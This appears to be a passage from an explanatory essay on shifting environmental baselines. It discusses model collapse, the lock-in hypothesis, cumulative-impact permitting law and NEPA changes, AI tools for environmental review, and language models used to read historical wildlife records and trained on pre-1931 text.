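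Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. The models became worse at predicting real text, and later ones sometimes wrote text that the original model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

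### Keeping the real data

Developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices by training series of small language models on simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.) Errors rose with every round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. The amount of data did not explain this difference, because errors also rose with equally large datasets made only of the latest model's stories.

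A simple linear model shows why keeping the data helps. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of squared error, and the total grows without limit. If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/i of the data in round i. Its random error moves the result by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is then proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

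which never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds there are.

Rare things can disappear from a model's output even when its average error is low. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the pictures still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Dead wood and slowworms might disappear from pictures of nature in the same way.

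The calculation also assumes that errors are random. A generator that always flatters nature pushes the data in the same direction every time, and those pushes add up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no upper limit, though it grows very slowly. Suppose that 10% of real forest photographs show dead wood, and that every generator draws it half as often as it appears in the training data. If all batches are the same size, the results after nine rounds are:

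| What developers train on | Pictures with dead wood |
|---|---|
| Only the newest AI pictures | 0.02% |
| The original photographs and all AI pictures so far | 3.5% |
| The same, plus an equal batch of new photographs each round | 7.1% |

With new photographs in every round, the share never falls below 6.7%. Keeping old photographs slows the loss, but stopping it requires a steady supply of new ones. The new photographs must also be representative, because pictures from people who avoid photographing dead wood would not help.

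Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 publications and found eight different definitions of model collapse. They conclude that the catastrophic forms depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat. This loss matters most for shifting baselines, because a model could write fluently and score well on most tests while steadily losing information about unusual habitats.

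Training on AI output isn't always harmful. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources. Using several models can also help. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided the same data among one, two, four or 16 small models and trained them on their combined output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first, but a group of four had the lowest average error over all ten rounds. If a few companies' generators supply most new pictures of nature, the habits those generators share may have more effect on later models.

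Wartmann and Cary suggest that conservation organizations could use the loop by publishing more varied pictures and descriptions for later models to learn from. That seems sensible, but a few thousand pictures are a tiny part of a large image model's training data. It would probably help more if developers could tell AI pictures from photographs. Rillig and colleagues recommend labeling AI content in scientific work with machine-readable information about its origin.

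Such labels would be especially useful for environmental records. Rillig and colleagues suggest that AI could fill gaps in satellite data, for example on cloudy days. If a generator filled a gap during a drought with the greenery of an average year, the record would understate the damage. A later model could not correct for this unless labels showed which images were real. Old books and surveys have the advantage of predating AI output.

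### The lock-in hypothesis

Models and users could also reinforce each other's beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn from people who have become more confident in those beliefs. Eventually a population may settle on a false belief that new evidence can hardly change.

Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all estimating the same unknown number. Each person keeps making imperfect measurements and tells the AI system their current estimate. The system combines the estimates and reports the result to everyone. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count their own measurements twice and become overconfident. They pass that overconfidence on in the next round.

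The outcome depends on how much weight the AI system gives to each person (λ₁) and how much each person gives to the system (λ₂). Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, repeated opinions gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. A group of 100 people crosses it if both weights exceed 0.1. In simulations, the group approached the right answer just below the threshold, at 0.9, but settled on a wrong one in all 15 runs at 1.1.

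For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the formula would predict lock-in even at very low levels of trust, unless trust falls as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust generally does fall, since people may give a poll of millions less weight than a talk with five friends. Their model also omits conversations between people and anything the AI system learns from other sources, such as fish surveys.

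They then simulated the process with language models. One model played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an authority that summarized those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, the simulated people converged on an extreme view. But these were language models instructed to trust an authority, and they received no new evidence from the world, so real people might behave quite differently.

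The third test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over time among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The researchers also looked for sudden changes when the site switched to a new model version, because most other influences should change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

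This evidence is suggestive but weak. New versions differ in many ways besides containing newer human opinions, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped. People may also have begun using the chatbot for a narrower range of tasks without changing their minds about anything. The researchers did not check whether users' beliefs became more confident or less accurate, and did not examine beliefs about nature.

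Lock-in, if it occurs, would tend to stop a baseline from moving. Contact with AI evidently doesn't make every judgment stop changing, since users' standards for chatbots on Arena kept rising for over a year. But if it did fix beliefs about the sea while fishers still remembered the groupers, a high baseline could outlast those fishers. If the memory had already gone, people would keep the lower baseline and might dismiss the old catch records that could correct it.

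## Environmental permits decided one project at a time

Good records of a habitat's past do not protect it if the officials who approve new projects never have to look at those records. Officials usually decide on one project at a time, and each loss may seem too small to justify a refusal. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called the general problem the "tyranny of small decisions". He argued, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), that a hundred customers can each make a small choice and together produce a result they would have voted against. His example was Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains. Most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but they traveled by car, bus and plane instead.

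The environmental scientist William Odum applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes because people converted hundreds of small tracts, though nobody had planned to lose that much. Drainage canals, roads and retirement villages, added one at a time, damaged the Florida Everglades. Fishermen each took one more green turtle even though they knew the species was threatened, so this kind of loss can happen without anyone forgetting the past.

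Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, but he cited no survey, and some people may have valued the new houses more. His stronger point is that nobody asked the public. He wanted officials and scientists to consider whole regions, but doubted they would, because both groups are mostly rewarded for solving small problems.

### A rule that every project passes

Suppose that a habitat covers 1,000 hectares and that each new project destroys 2% of what remains. An agency approves any project that removes less than 5% of the habitat as it stands at the time. After n projects, the area left is

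1,000 × 0.98ⁿ hectares

| Project | Habitat before it (hectares) | Loss from this project (hectares) | Total loss from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5th | 922 | 18 | 9.6% |
| 6th | 904 | 18 | 11.4% |
| 20th | 681 | 14 | 33.2% |
| 35th | 503 | 10 | 50.7% |

Every project passes, and after 35 of them about half the habitat is gone. The agency is using an extreme moving baseline, which it replaces after every approval. If it instead capped the total loss at 10% of the original area, it would approve five projects and reject the sixth.

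The cap needs both a fixed baseline and a running total of losses. If the agency compared each project with the original 1,000 hectares but still judged it alone, the 35th project would pass even more easily, because it removes only 1% of the original area. The cap would also fail if each new set of officials treated the habitat they inherited as the original. Restarting the count after every five projects would allow all 35, just as having no cap would.

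A limit on each project also rewards developers for splitting projects up. A project that would destroy 10% of the habitat fails the 5% test, but the developer could apply separately for three stages that each remove about 3.5% of the remaining habitat, and all three would pass.

The cap can block a sixth project that does slightly less damage than the first and is much more useful, such as a hospital that comes after five golf courses. The hospital could go ahead if its builders restore about 14 hectares, which would bring the total loss back to 10%. That helps only if the restored land is as good as the land the hospital replaces.

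### Dams, salmon and a hypothetical river

American judges had to rule on a similar method in a long dispute over salmon. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must make sure their actions are not likely to jeopardize the survival of any species listed as threatened or endangered. The dispute concerned federal dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers and 13 listed populations of salmon and steelhead, a trout that migrates to the sea. Young fish have to pass a series of dams on their way to the ocean, and many die.

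The National Marine Fisheries Service advises the agencies that run the dams. In 2000 it found that the dams, operated as proposed, would jeopardize eight of the populations unless the government also took other measures to help the fish. A court rejected that opinion because some of the promised measures were too uncertain. In 2004 the Service concluded in a new opinion that ten more years of dam operations would jeopardize none of the 13. The Service had changed its method, and it did not point to any improvement in the condition of the fish.

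The Service now compared the proposed operations with a "reference operation", an imaginary schedule for running the existing dams that it considered the best for the fish. It also decided that the agencies had to do some of what they did for irrigation, flood control and electricity, and it treated the resulting harm as part of the background. It would consider how close the fish already were to extinction only if it found the proposed operations appreciably worse for them than this background.

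Comparing a proposed operation with a reference operation can make a serious change look minor. Suppose a salmon population can maintain itself as long as no more than 80% of its young die on the way to the sea. If 79% die under the reference operation and 81% die under the proposed one, the difference is only two percentage points, but the population goes from just growing to shrinking.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the method in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008). The judges wrote that it would allow a species to be gradually destroyed as long as each step was modest, and that the Endangered Species Act was meant to prevent such a "slow slide into oblivion". The Service had to judge the combined danger to the fish from the dam operations and the harm they were already suffering. It also had to consider the chances of both survival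 and recovery, because a species can survive for a long time in numbers too low to recover.

The judges ruled only on the Service's method, not on whether the dams would jeopardize the fish. The dams remain part of the background, so the Service did not have to compare the river with one that had no dams. Agencies may still act when a species is already in danger, as long as they do not make the danger worse. The test therefore resembles a fixed limit on the risk of extinction more than a requirement to restore past abundance. A salmon run could presumably satisfy it while remaining far smaller than before the dams.

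The Service had used the fuller analysis in its own opinions of 1995 and 2000, so forgetting does not explain its choice. The case shows that a method of comparison can have the same effect as a shifted baseline even when the people using it know the history. The legal vocabulary makes this harder to see because the "environmental baseline" in the regulations that the court applied includes the effects of past and present human activity. It therefore describes the river after the damage, not the earlier river that Pauly would use as a baseline.

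### What US law now requires

The Endangered Species Act covers only species already at risk of extinction. For most other environmental losses, the main federal law on reviewing projects is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. Before approving a major project, a federal agency must study its reasonably foreseeable effects. If these are likely to be significant, the agency publishes them in an environmental impact statement. But NEPA does not forbid harmful projects. In the 2% example, officials could read in a thorough statement that half the habitat had gone and still approve the next project.

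The cumulative effects, or impacts, of a project are its effects combined with those of other past, present and expected projects. The Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the U.S. president, defined them in regulations it issued in 1978. A 2020 revision changed the definition and a later rule restored it, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In February 2025 the Council withdrew all its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act, and it made the withdrawal final in January 2026.

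President Trump had revoked the 1977 executive order on which the National Environmental Policy Act regulations rested. The Council on Environmental Quality said it removed the regulations because, without that order, it might have no power to bind other agencies. The Council received about 108,000 public comments, some 90,000 of them form letters, according to its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It made no changes in response.

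Each agency now follows the statute and its own procedures. In February 2026 the Department of the Interior, which manages large areas of federal land, withdrew over 80% of its NEPA regulations. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* reports that the change removed the requirement to analyze direct, indirect and cumulative impacts. Most of the department's remaining procedures are in a handbook (Department of the Interior, 2026). Staff may still study cumulative effects, but the department's regulations no longer require it.

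In 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed what judges can demand of environmental reviews. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, meant largely to carry crude oil. A lower court had faulted the federal railway board for not studying enough of the consequences, including the effects of oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), agencies need not analyze the effects of projects that are separate in time or place or outside their control. Courts must also give agencies' reviews "substantial deference".

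*Seven County* concerned other projects connected to the railway, not damage that earlier projects had already done along its route, so it doesn't clearly settle whether an agency may ignore past losses in the same habitat. But because the ruling defers to agencies, an agency that discusses those losses only briefly probably has a better chance of winning in court than before. This is an inference from the ruling, and later cases may limit it. The salmon decision interprets a different law, which *Seven County* did not address.

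### The case for faster permits

Supporters of these changes argue that environmental review had become a serious obstacle to building. The New York Times' *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025) reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the *Seven County* opinion, said courts had turned a small law into "a judicial oak that has hindered infrastructure development". He also said that agencies feared lawsuits and so spent more and more time writing longer and longer statements.

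This complaint resembles Odum's. Each extra study may be reasonable, but together they can prevent projects that most people want. A bridge can take ten years to approve without anyone having decided that it should. Delay can also harm the environment, because the same law covers power lines for clean electricity and projects to restore damaged ecosystems.

A longer review is also not necessarily better at showing long-term decline. A 900-page statement can describe today's wetland in great detail and leave out how large it was fifty years ago. In the 2% example, the total loss depends on how many projects the agency approves. With a cap on total loss, it could approve the first five in a week and still protect 90% of the habitat. Without a cap, faster approval speeds up the loss. At one project a year, half the habitat is gone in 35 years, and at two a year, in about half that time.

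### AI tools for environmental review

The US government is developing AI tools to speed up these reviews. The main project is PermitAI, at the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The work began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, according to Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025).

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory first had to collect the old reviews, which were scattered among agencies. Its collection, NEPATEC, contained 28,212 documents when the laboratory's *Faster, More Informed Environmental Permitting with AI-Guided Support* (2024) appeared. By June 2026 it had more than 140,000, covering over 50 years, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). Officials can search the collection in ordinary language with a tool called SearchNEPA.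 Other PermitAI tools help them process public comments and draft sections of new reviews.

An early test showed that language models had trouble with such long documents. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting*, Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2024) asked five models 1,590 questions about nine impact statements. The models averaged about 65% with no document and 63% with the whole document. They averaged 74% when a search program first picked out three relevant extracts, and 77% when they were given exactly the right passage.

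About half the questions had yes-or-no answers, which helps explain why the models scored high without a document. Two of the models received shortened versions of the longest statements. All five models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

*DraftNEPABench*, a newer test, evaluates writing instead of answers. Acharya, Lakha and colleagues worked with 19 experts to prepare its 102 tasks, based on published impact statements. For each task, a coding agent (a model that can open files, run programs and revise its own work) had to draft a section from reference documents, six on average. Three language models graded every draft from 1 to 5, and experts graded drafts for 25 of the tasks.

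| Agent and model | Accuracy (AI graders) | Clarity (AI graders) | Overall (AI graders) | Overall (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 3.43 |

The drafts were clearer than they were accurate, which is risky because a busy official may trust a well-written paragraph with a wrong number in it. In several cases, though, experts judged Claude Code's drafts to be at least as good as the published text. The experts' scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the experts saw only the draft that the AI graders had rated highest for each agent and task. On the other hand, all three companies have since released more capable models.

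OpenAI (2026), which took part in the study, reports that agents could save experts one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time. It expects approval times to fall eventually from months to weeks. Even if drafting took up the whole process, a 15% saving would only shorten twelve months to a little over ten. Cutting approval times to weeks would need much better tools, simpler procedures, or both.

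### Copying a present-day baseline

In both tests, the correct baseline is a description of the present. One passage that Meyur and colleagues used comes from a review of a new heating and power system at Fort Wainwright, an army base in Alaska. The review uses current data on population, jobs and housing as the baseline for judging the project. The expected answer to a question about how to establish the baseline is to collect current data. Acharya and colleagues describe the "affected environment" section of an impact statement as an account of current conditions that serves as a baseline. Of the 100 tasks that they classified by section type, 68 included such an account.

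An agency needs a description of a wetland's current condition to predict what a new road will do to it. But it is a mistake to use the same description to judge how much loss is acceptable. People writing environmental reviews could make that mistake long before AI, so a model that learned it from their reviews would be repeating a human error.

The grading could reinforce the habit. The graders compared each draft with the published section, and the AI graders tended to mark drafts down for including newer information than the original authors used. Acharya and colleagues told the experts to accept such information. An agent that added fifty years of history might also lose points, although nobody has tested this.

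A model could also copy figures from the wrong year. OpenAI warns that models may not point out that their sources are out of date unless told to. Suppose an agent drafting the review for the 35th project in the example takes the habitat's area from the review for the 20th. It will report 681 hectares when only 503 are left, which makes the habitat look healthier than it is. With a current survey, it would correctly report 503 hectares and a further loss of 2%, but neither draft would mention the original 1,000 hectares.

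The agents in these tests worked from detailed instructions about what each section should contain, so an agency might correct for a shifted baseline in a single review simply by also asking for the earliest reliable measurement of the habitat, its source, and the total change since then. Someone would still need to check the draft, because accuracy was the agents' main weakness.

### Adding up thousands of reviews

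The same archive could greatly reduce the work of cumulative assessment. NEPATEC contains about seven million pages and more than a million maps, according to slides from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. At two minutes a page, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 117 years to read it all. A program could find every review of a particular wetland, extract the recorded area and predicted loss from each, and sort the results by date.

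The old descriptions of current conditions would then become useful, because comparing them would reveal a decline that no single description shows. In the example, the first review records 1,000 hectares and the 35th records 503. The laboratory is also developing software that turns the maps in old reviews into digital layers with known locations. These could show where projects overlap, which is hard to tell from written descriptions. The laboratory presents this work mainly as a way to speed up permits. Its use for measuring total losses is an inference about what the data would allow.

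Simply adding up the predicted losses would be unreliable. The archive contains both draft and final impact statements, so a program that didn't match them would count some projects twice. Developers never build some approved projects, and others do more or less damage than expected. If a program missed a third of the lost area in the example, it would report a loss of about 338 hectares instead of 507. Comparing the recorded areas from different years would reveal an error of that size if the reviews measured the same habitat in the same way.

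Some losses would be missing altogether. Many small projects skip detailed review under categorical exclusions, which cover kinds of projects that normally have no significant effect. The files for these projects may contain no measurements. Decisions like these are the ones that concerned Odum. Projects that need no federal approval or money are usually absent too.

The archive also starts too late for some habitats. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their coastal marshes between 1950 and 1970, and NEPA reviews began in 1970. Even a program that read every review perfectly would take the marsh left in 1970 as its starting point. It would need older maps, photographs or surveys to establish the earlier area.

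Neither of the two tests asked a model to combine losses across many reviews. A reasonable trial would use several wetlands that scientists had surveyed independently for decades. A model would reconstruct the wetlands' changes in size from the reviews alone, and researchers would compare the results with the surveys. The trial should include wetlands that grew or stayed the same, to check that the model doesn't find a decline everywhere.

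If the method worked, cost would no longer be a good reason to leave cumulative effects out of a review. Agencies under pressure to approve projects quickly might still leave them out, but other people could do the work, because the laboratory plans to extend its search tools to the public. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting. Public Oversight Must Keep Up* says that searchable reviews could help advocates, researchers and agencies understand past decisions. Before officials decided on a project, a local group could then tell them how much of a wetland earlier projects had destroyed, though NEPA would still allow them to approve it.

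## Using AI to recover older records

US environmental reviews start in 1970, but archives hold much older descriptions of wildlife. Many are handwritten, and most use words such as "rare" or "common" instead of counts. Language models can turn thousands of these descriptions into figures that researchers can compare with the present. This is the strongest case for using AI to correct shifting baselines, because the older information often exists but nobody has had time to read it.

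In 1845 the Kingdom of Bavaria asked its 119 forestry offices which of 44 kinds of animal lived in their districts, and whether each was common or rare. Every office replied. *Quantitative and qualitative Data on historical Vertebrate Distributions in Bavaria 1845* (Rehbein, Escobari and colleagues, 2025) presents the replies as 5,467 entries taken from about 520 handwritten pages. The foresters were trained in zoology, and their reports include the last records of beavers in Bavaria before they died out there around 1867.

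The foresters' wording matters because a list of where each species occurred can mislead. Otters and roe deer each lived in 116 of the 119 districts. According to *From Historical Archives to Algorithms* (2025), which analyzes the same survey, foresters often called the otter rare and more often called the deer common. Otters were probably already declining, which a map of presence and absence would not show.

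### Ranking descriptions four at a time

In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025) tested whether language models could estimate abundance from the foresters' words. They first had models sort the descriptions into seven classes, from abundant to extinct. GPT-4 chose the same class as a human reader 70% of the time, but it chose the rare classes too often. A smaller model trained on human labels reached 77%.

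With seven classes, the designer must also decide where "common" ends and "abundant" begins. Best-worst scaling avoids this by using only relative judgments. A model reads four descriptions and picks the ones that convey the most and the fewest animals. Suppose ducks are described as covering the river in whole swarms, roe deer as living in almost all parts of the forest, adders as not appearing very often, and lynxes as very rarely crossing over from Tyrol. Picking the ducks as the most and the lynxes as the fewest settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the deer and the adders open.

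Haider and colleagues took 1,000 descriptions of animals that were present and put each into eight different sets, which made 2,000 sets. Each description then received a score:

s = (times picked as most − times picked as fewest)/8

They rescaled this to run from 0 to 1. A description that the model picked as most abundant six times and never as least abundant has s = 0.75, or 0.875 after rescaling. The roe deer description received about this score.

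To check the models, seven German-speaking postgraduates each judged 50 sets. The table gives the average agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Who judged the same sets | Most abundant | Least abundant | Both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| A person and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
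| A person and Ministral-8B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The two larger models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is a modest standard because the people often disagreed, though combining eight judgments of each description should cancel some of the errors. This was also the only direct comparison with human rankings. Haider and colleagues then trained a small model that explained 73% of the variation in GPT-4's scores, but that figure measures how well it copied GPT-4. The small model's estimates rose in the right order across the seven human classes but were unreliable for the most abundant animals.

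The scale also gives "does not nest here" and "no longer occurs" the same score of zero, although only the second indicates a loss. That distinction matters most for a shifting baseline, so anyone using the method to study decline would have to label extinctions separately.

Haider and colleagues call their approach more cost-effective than labeling by hand but give no prices. The 2,000 requests were short, so they probably cost at most a few tens of dollars. A person labeling by hand at 20 seconds per set would need about 11 hours, so the saving is small for one survey but would be large for a hundred. Most of the work came earlier, in transcribing the handwriting. The software got about 7% of characters wrong, and specialists in old scripts corrected its output by hand.

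A more basic problem is that the foresters had their own baselines. Rehbein and colleagues warn that *häufig* ("frequent") may have meant different things to different foresters and may have changed meaning since. A forester who had grown up with few otters might have called a handful frequent. The model ranks the words, so its scores reflect his idea of normal. If researchers mixed descriptions from several centuries, the model could add its own bias, as the models that read old German weather reports did. The Bavarian replies all date from one summer, which rules out drift over time within the survey.

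### Comparing 1845 with the present

*180 years later* (Engel, 2026) compared the foresters' reports from the survey with modern records of 42 species in Bavaria. It found that 22 now occur more widely than in 1845 and 18 less widely. Wolves, lynxes, cranes, storks and mute swans have spread, while otters, martens, red deer, black grouse and capercaillies (large forest grouse) have retreated. Assuming that wildlife had simply declined since 1845 would therefore be wrong for more than half of these species.

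Engel's comparison is based on how widely a species occurs, so it can miss when a species has become much less common but still lives in all the same places. The abundance scores could help detect such declines, but only if modern surveys provided data to compare them with.

NFDI's *From archive to modern research* reports that users had downloaded the data more than 6,500 times since November 2024 and that seven scientific publications had used them.

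### Newspapers, logbooks and spiders

Researchers elsewhere face the same shortage of reading time. A two-year project at the University of Turku searched digitized Finnish newspapers for the past ranges of animals and plants. There was too much material to cover all 13,782 candidate species, so the team selected 80, including some whose ranges it already knew had changed. This was sensible with limited time, but such a selection is unlikely to reveal a decline that nobody suspects. A program that could read the material on all 13,782 species might find one.

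Ship logbooks are another large source. *Nineteenth century global wind data from historical New England whaling ship voyages* (Ummenhofer, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses whalers' written descriptions of the wind to study conditions between 1820 and 1900. *Old Texts, New Tech, Better Theory* (Stein Freitas, Carr and colleagues, 2025) applies machine learning to weather descriptions in logbooks. The datasets listed for *CHURRO* (2025), a model that reads historical pages, include logbook pages from the ships *Jeannette* and *Albatross*.

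Language models can also collect scattered observations from scientific publications. In *ARETE*, Branco, Benedek and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to extract places where people had found 100 spider species. The known extent of these species' ranges grew about a thousandfold on average, partly because the new records included places where the spiders used to live. But extent usually means the area of a shape drawn around all the records, so a single misread place name can greatly inflate it. Branco and colleagues recommend that researchers check selected species by hand.

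In all these projects, someone can check the result against a document. Answers from a model's memory are less reliable. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five models on 21,955 species without giving them any documents. The models classified the species correctly 94.9% of the time but gave the right conservation status only 27.2% of the time. These models are over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

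### Models that learned only from old text

Some researchers have gone further and trained language models almost entirely on older text. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, the 1913 model, on English text going back to 1700, nearly 98% of it from Harvard's library books. The text came to 54 billion tokens, which is few by modern standards, so they trained the model on it about two and a half times over. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases. Ranke-4B, built by economic historians, is a family of smaller models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 and 80 billion tokens of training text.

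Teaching such a model to answer questions can easily introduce modern knowledge, because the usual examples come from living people or modern AI. Luo and colleagues therefore built every answer from a passage written before 1914, using only words from that passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to fit these answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

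To test whether the cutoff held, Luo and colleagues measured how surprised the models were by 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. Surprise here is a calculation from the probability, P, that a model gives to the description of an event and its year:

surprise = −log₂(P)/length of the text in bytes

If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰, the surprise is 80 bits, or 0.8 bits per byte. If it gives another description of the same length a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Dividing by length lets us compare long and short descriptions fairly.

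For the models trained on old text, surprise began to rise shortly before the training cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, surprise stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events. The rise probably began before the cutoff because people had written little about the latest events by then.

A few leaks may not show up in an average, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. In the table, the lower figure in each range includes only answers with the right year and correct details, while the higher one also includes answers with correct details but without the right year.

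| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff that it could explain | Events after the cutoff that it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0.0–0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0% |

A model that can explain few events from its own period would also fail to explain most later events, even if they were in its training data. TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score in the last column is therefore almost no evidence that its training data excludes later events. Talkie, the most capable of the four models, could name the US president in 1936.

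### An observer from 1913

A model of this kind might show what people once took for granted about nature. Luo and colleagues did not test what their model treats as normal for a sea or forest, but their surprise measure could be used to do so. A researcher could give TypewriterLM one sentence that calls a ten-pound cod large and another that calls a fifty-pound cod large, then calculate how much higher the first sentence's surprise score is. The same calculation for a modern model would show whether its standard for a large cod is lower. Comparing these differences, instead of the raw scores, would account for the older model's higher surprise scores for all modern phrasing.

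The answer would need careful interpretation. Most of TypewriterLM's text is spread across the nineteenth century, so what it describes as normal would blend many decades. People also write about exceptional fish more than average ones. By 1913, mechanized fishing had been under way for decades, so the model's descriptions of cod would already reflect a depleted sea.

There is some evidence that talking to such a model changes how people see the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predict whether that model would judge various situations good or bad. Those who talked with Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral, the illusion Mastroianni and Gilbert described. But the two models differ in much more than their cutoffs, and Yakura and colleagues say that Talkie's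 answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed. Correcting a shifted baseline would also require the opposite change, because people would have to see the past as richer than they thought.

Old records contain outdated attitudes as well as useful knowledge. One forester in the Bavarian survey wrote that the wildcat had "unfortunately" not yet been completely eradicated. A model trained on such text might learn how common wildcats were but also recommend shooting them.

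### Whose words, and how well scanned

Much of what people saw in the past never reached print. Parliamentary and legal proceedings make up 37% of the training text for *TimeCapsule* (2026), the model with the 1875 cutoff. TypewriterLM's training text comes mainly from the United States and Britain. A fisher's knowledge of his own bay would appear in either collection only if someone more educated wrote it down. Even the Bavarian survey probably left out private forests, which were unusually common in Lower Bavaria, so few reports of an animal there may mean only that nobody asked about those forests.

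Most languages also have much less text. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) gathered 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, enough for a model of only 349 million parameters. Kocur tried to correct a sample by hand, but 45% of the passages were too badly scanned to repair.

Newer scanning software uses a language model to guess unclear words from context, which usually helps. But *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) explains that on badly damaged pages, this reliance on expected language can produce fluent text that is not on the page. Because the model is trained mostly on modern writing, its guesses could bring modern ideas of what is normal into the older records meant to correct them. Talkie's developers avoided such software for this reason and accepted the cruder errors of conventional scanning.

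Modern text also gets into the training data when library catalogs misdate it. TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals that the catalog dated by the year the series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. Filtering by the years mentioned in a text is unreliable too. Kocur found an encyclopedia that appeared to mention 1989 because the scanner had misread 1289.

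### Telling a modern model to forget

Asking a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 would be much cheaper. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested this by giving GPT-4o passages from books of 1905–1914 and asking it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to date prose, typically placed its continuations in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. A far smaller model, trained only on books from 1880–1914 at an estimated cost of $1,440, closely matched the period's style but was less coherent.

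Text from a modern model fine-tuned on period passages fooled the dating program but fooled human readers less often. Experts saw four answers to each question, one from the period and three from AI models, and tried to pick the genuine one. They chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The questions covered subjects that people understood differently then, such as beriberi, which many blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start.

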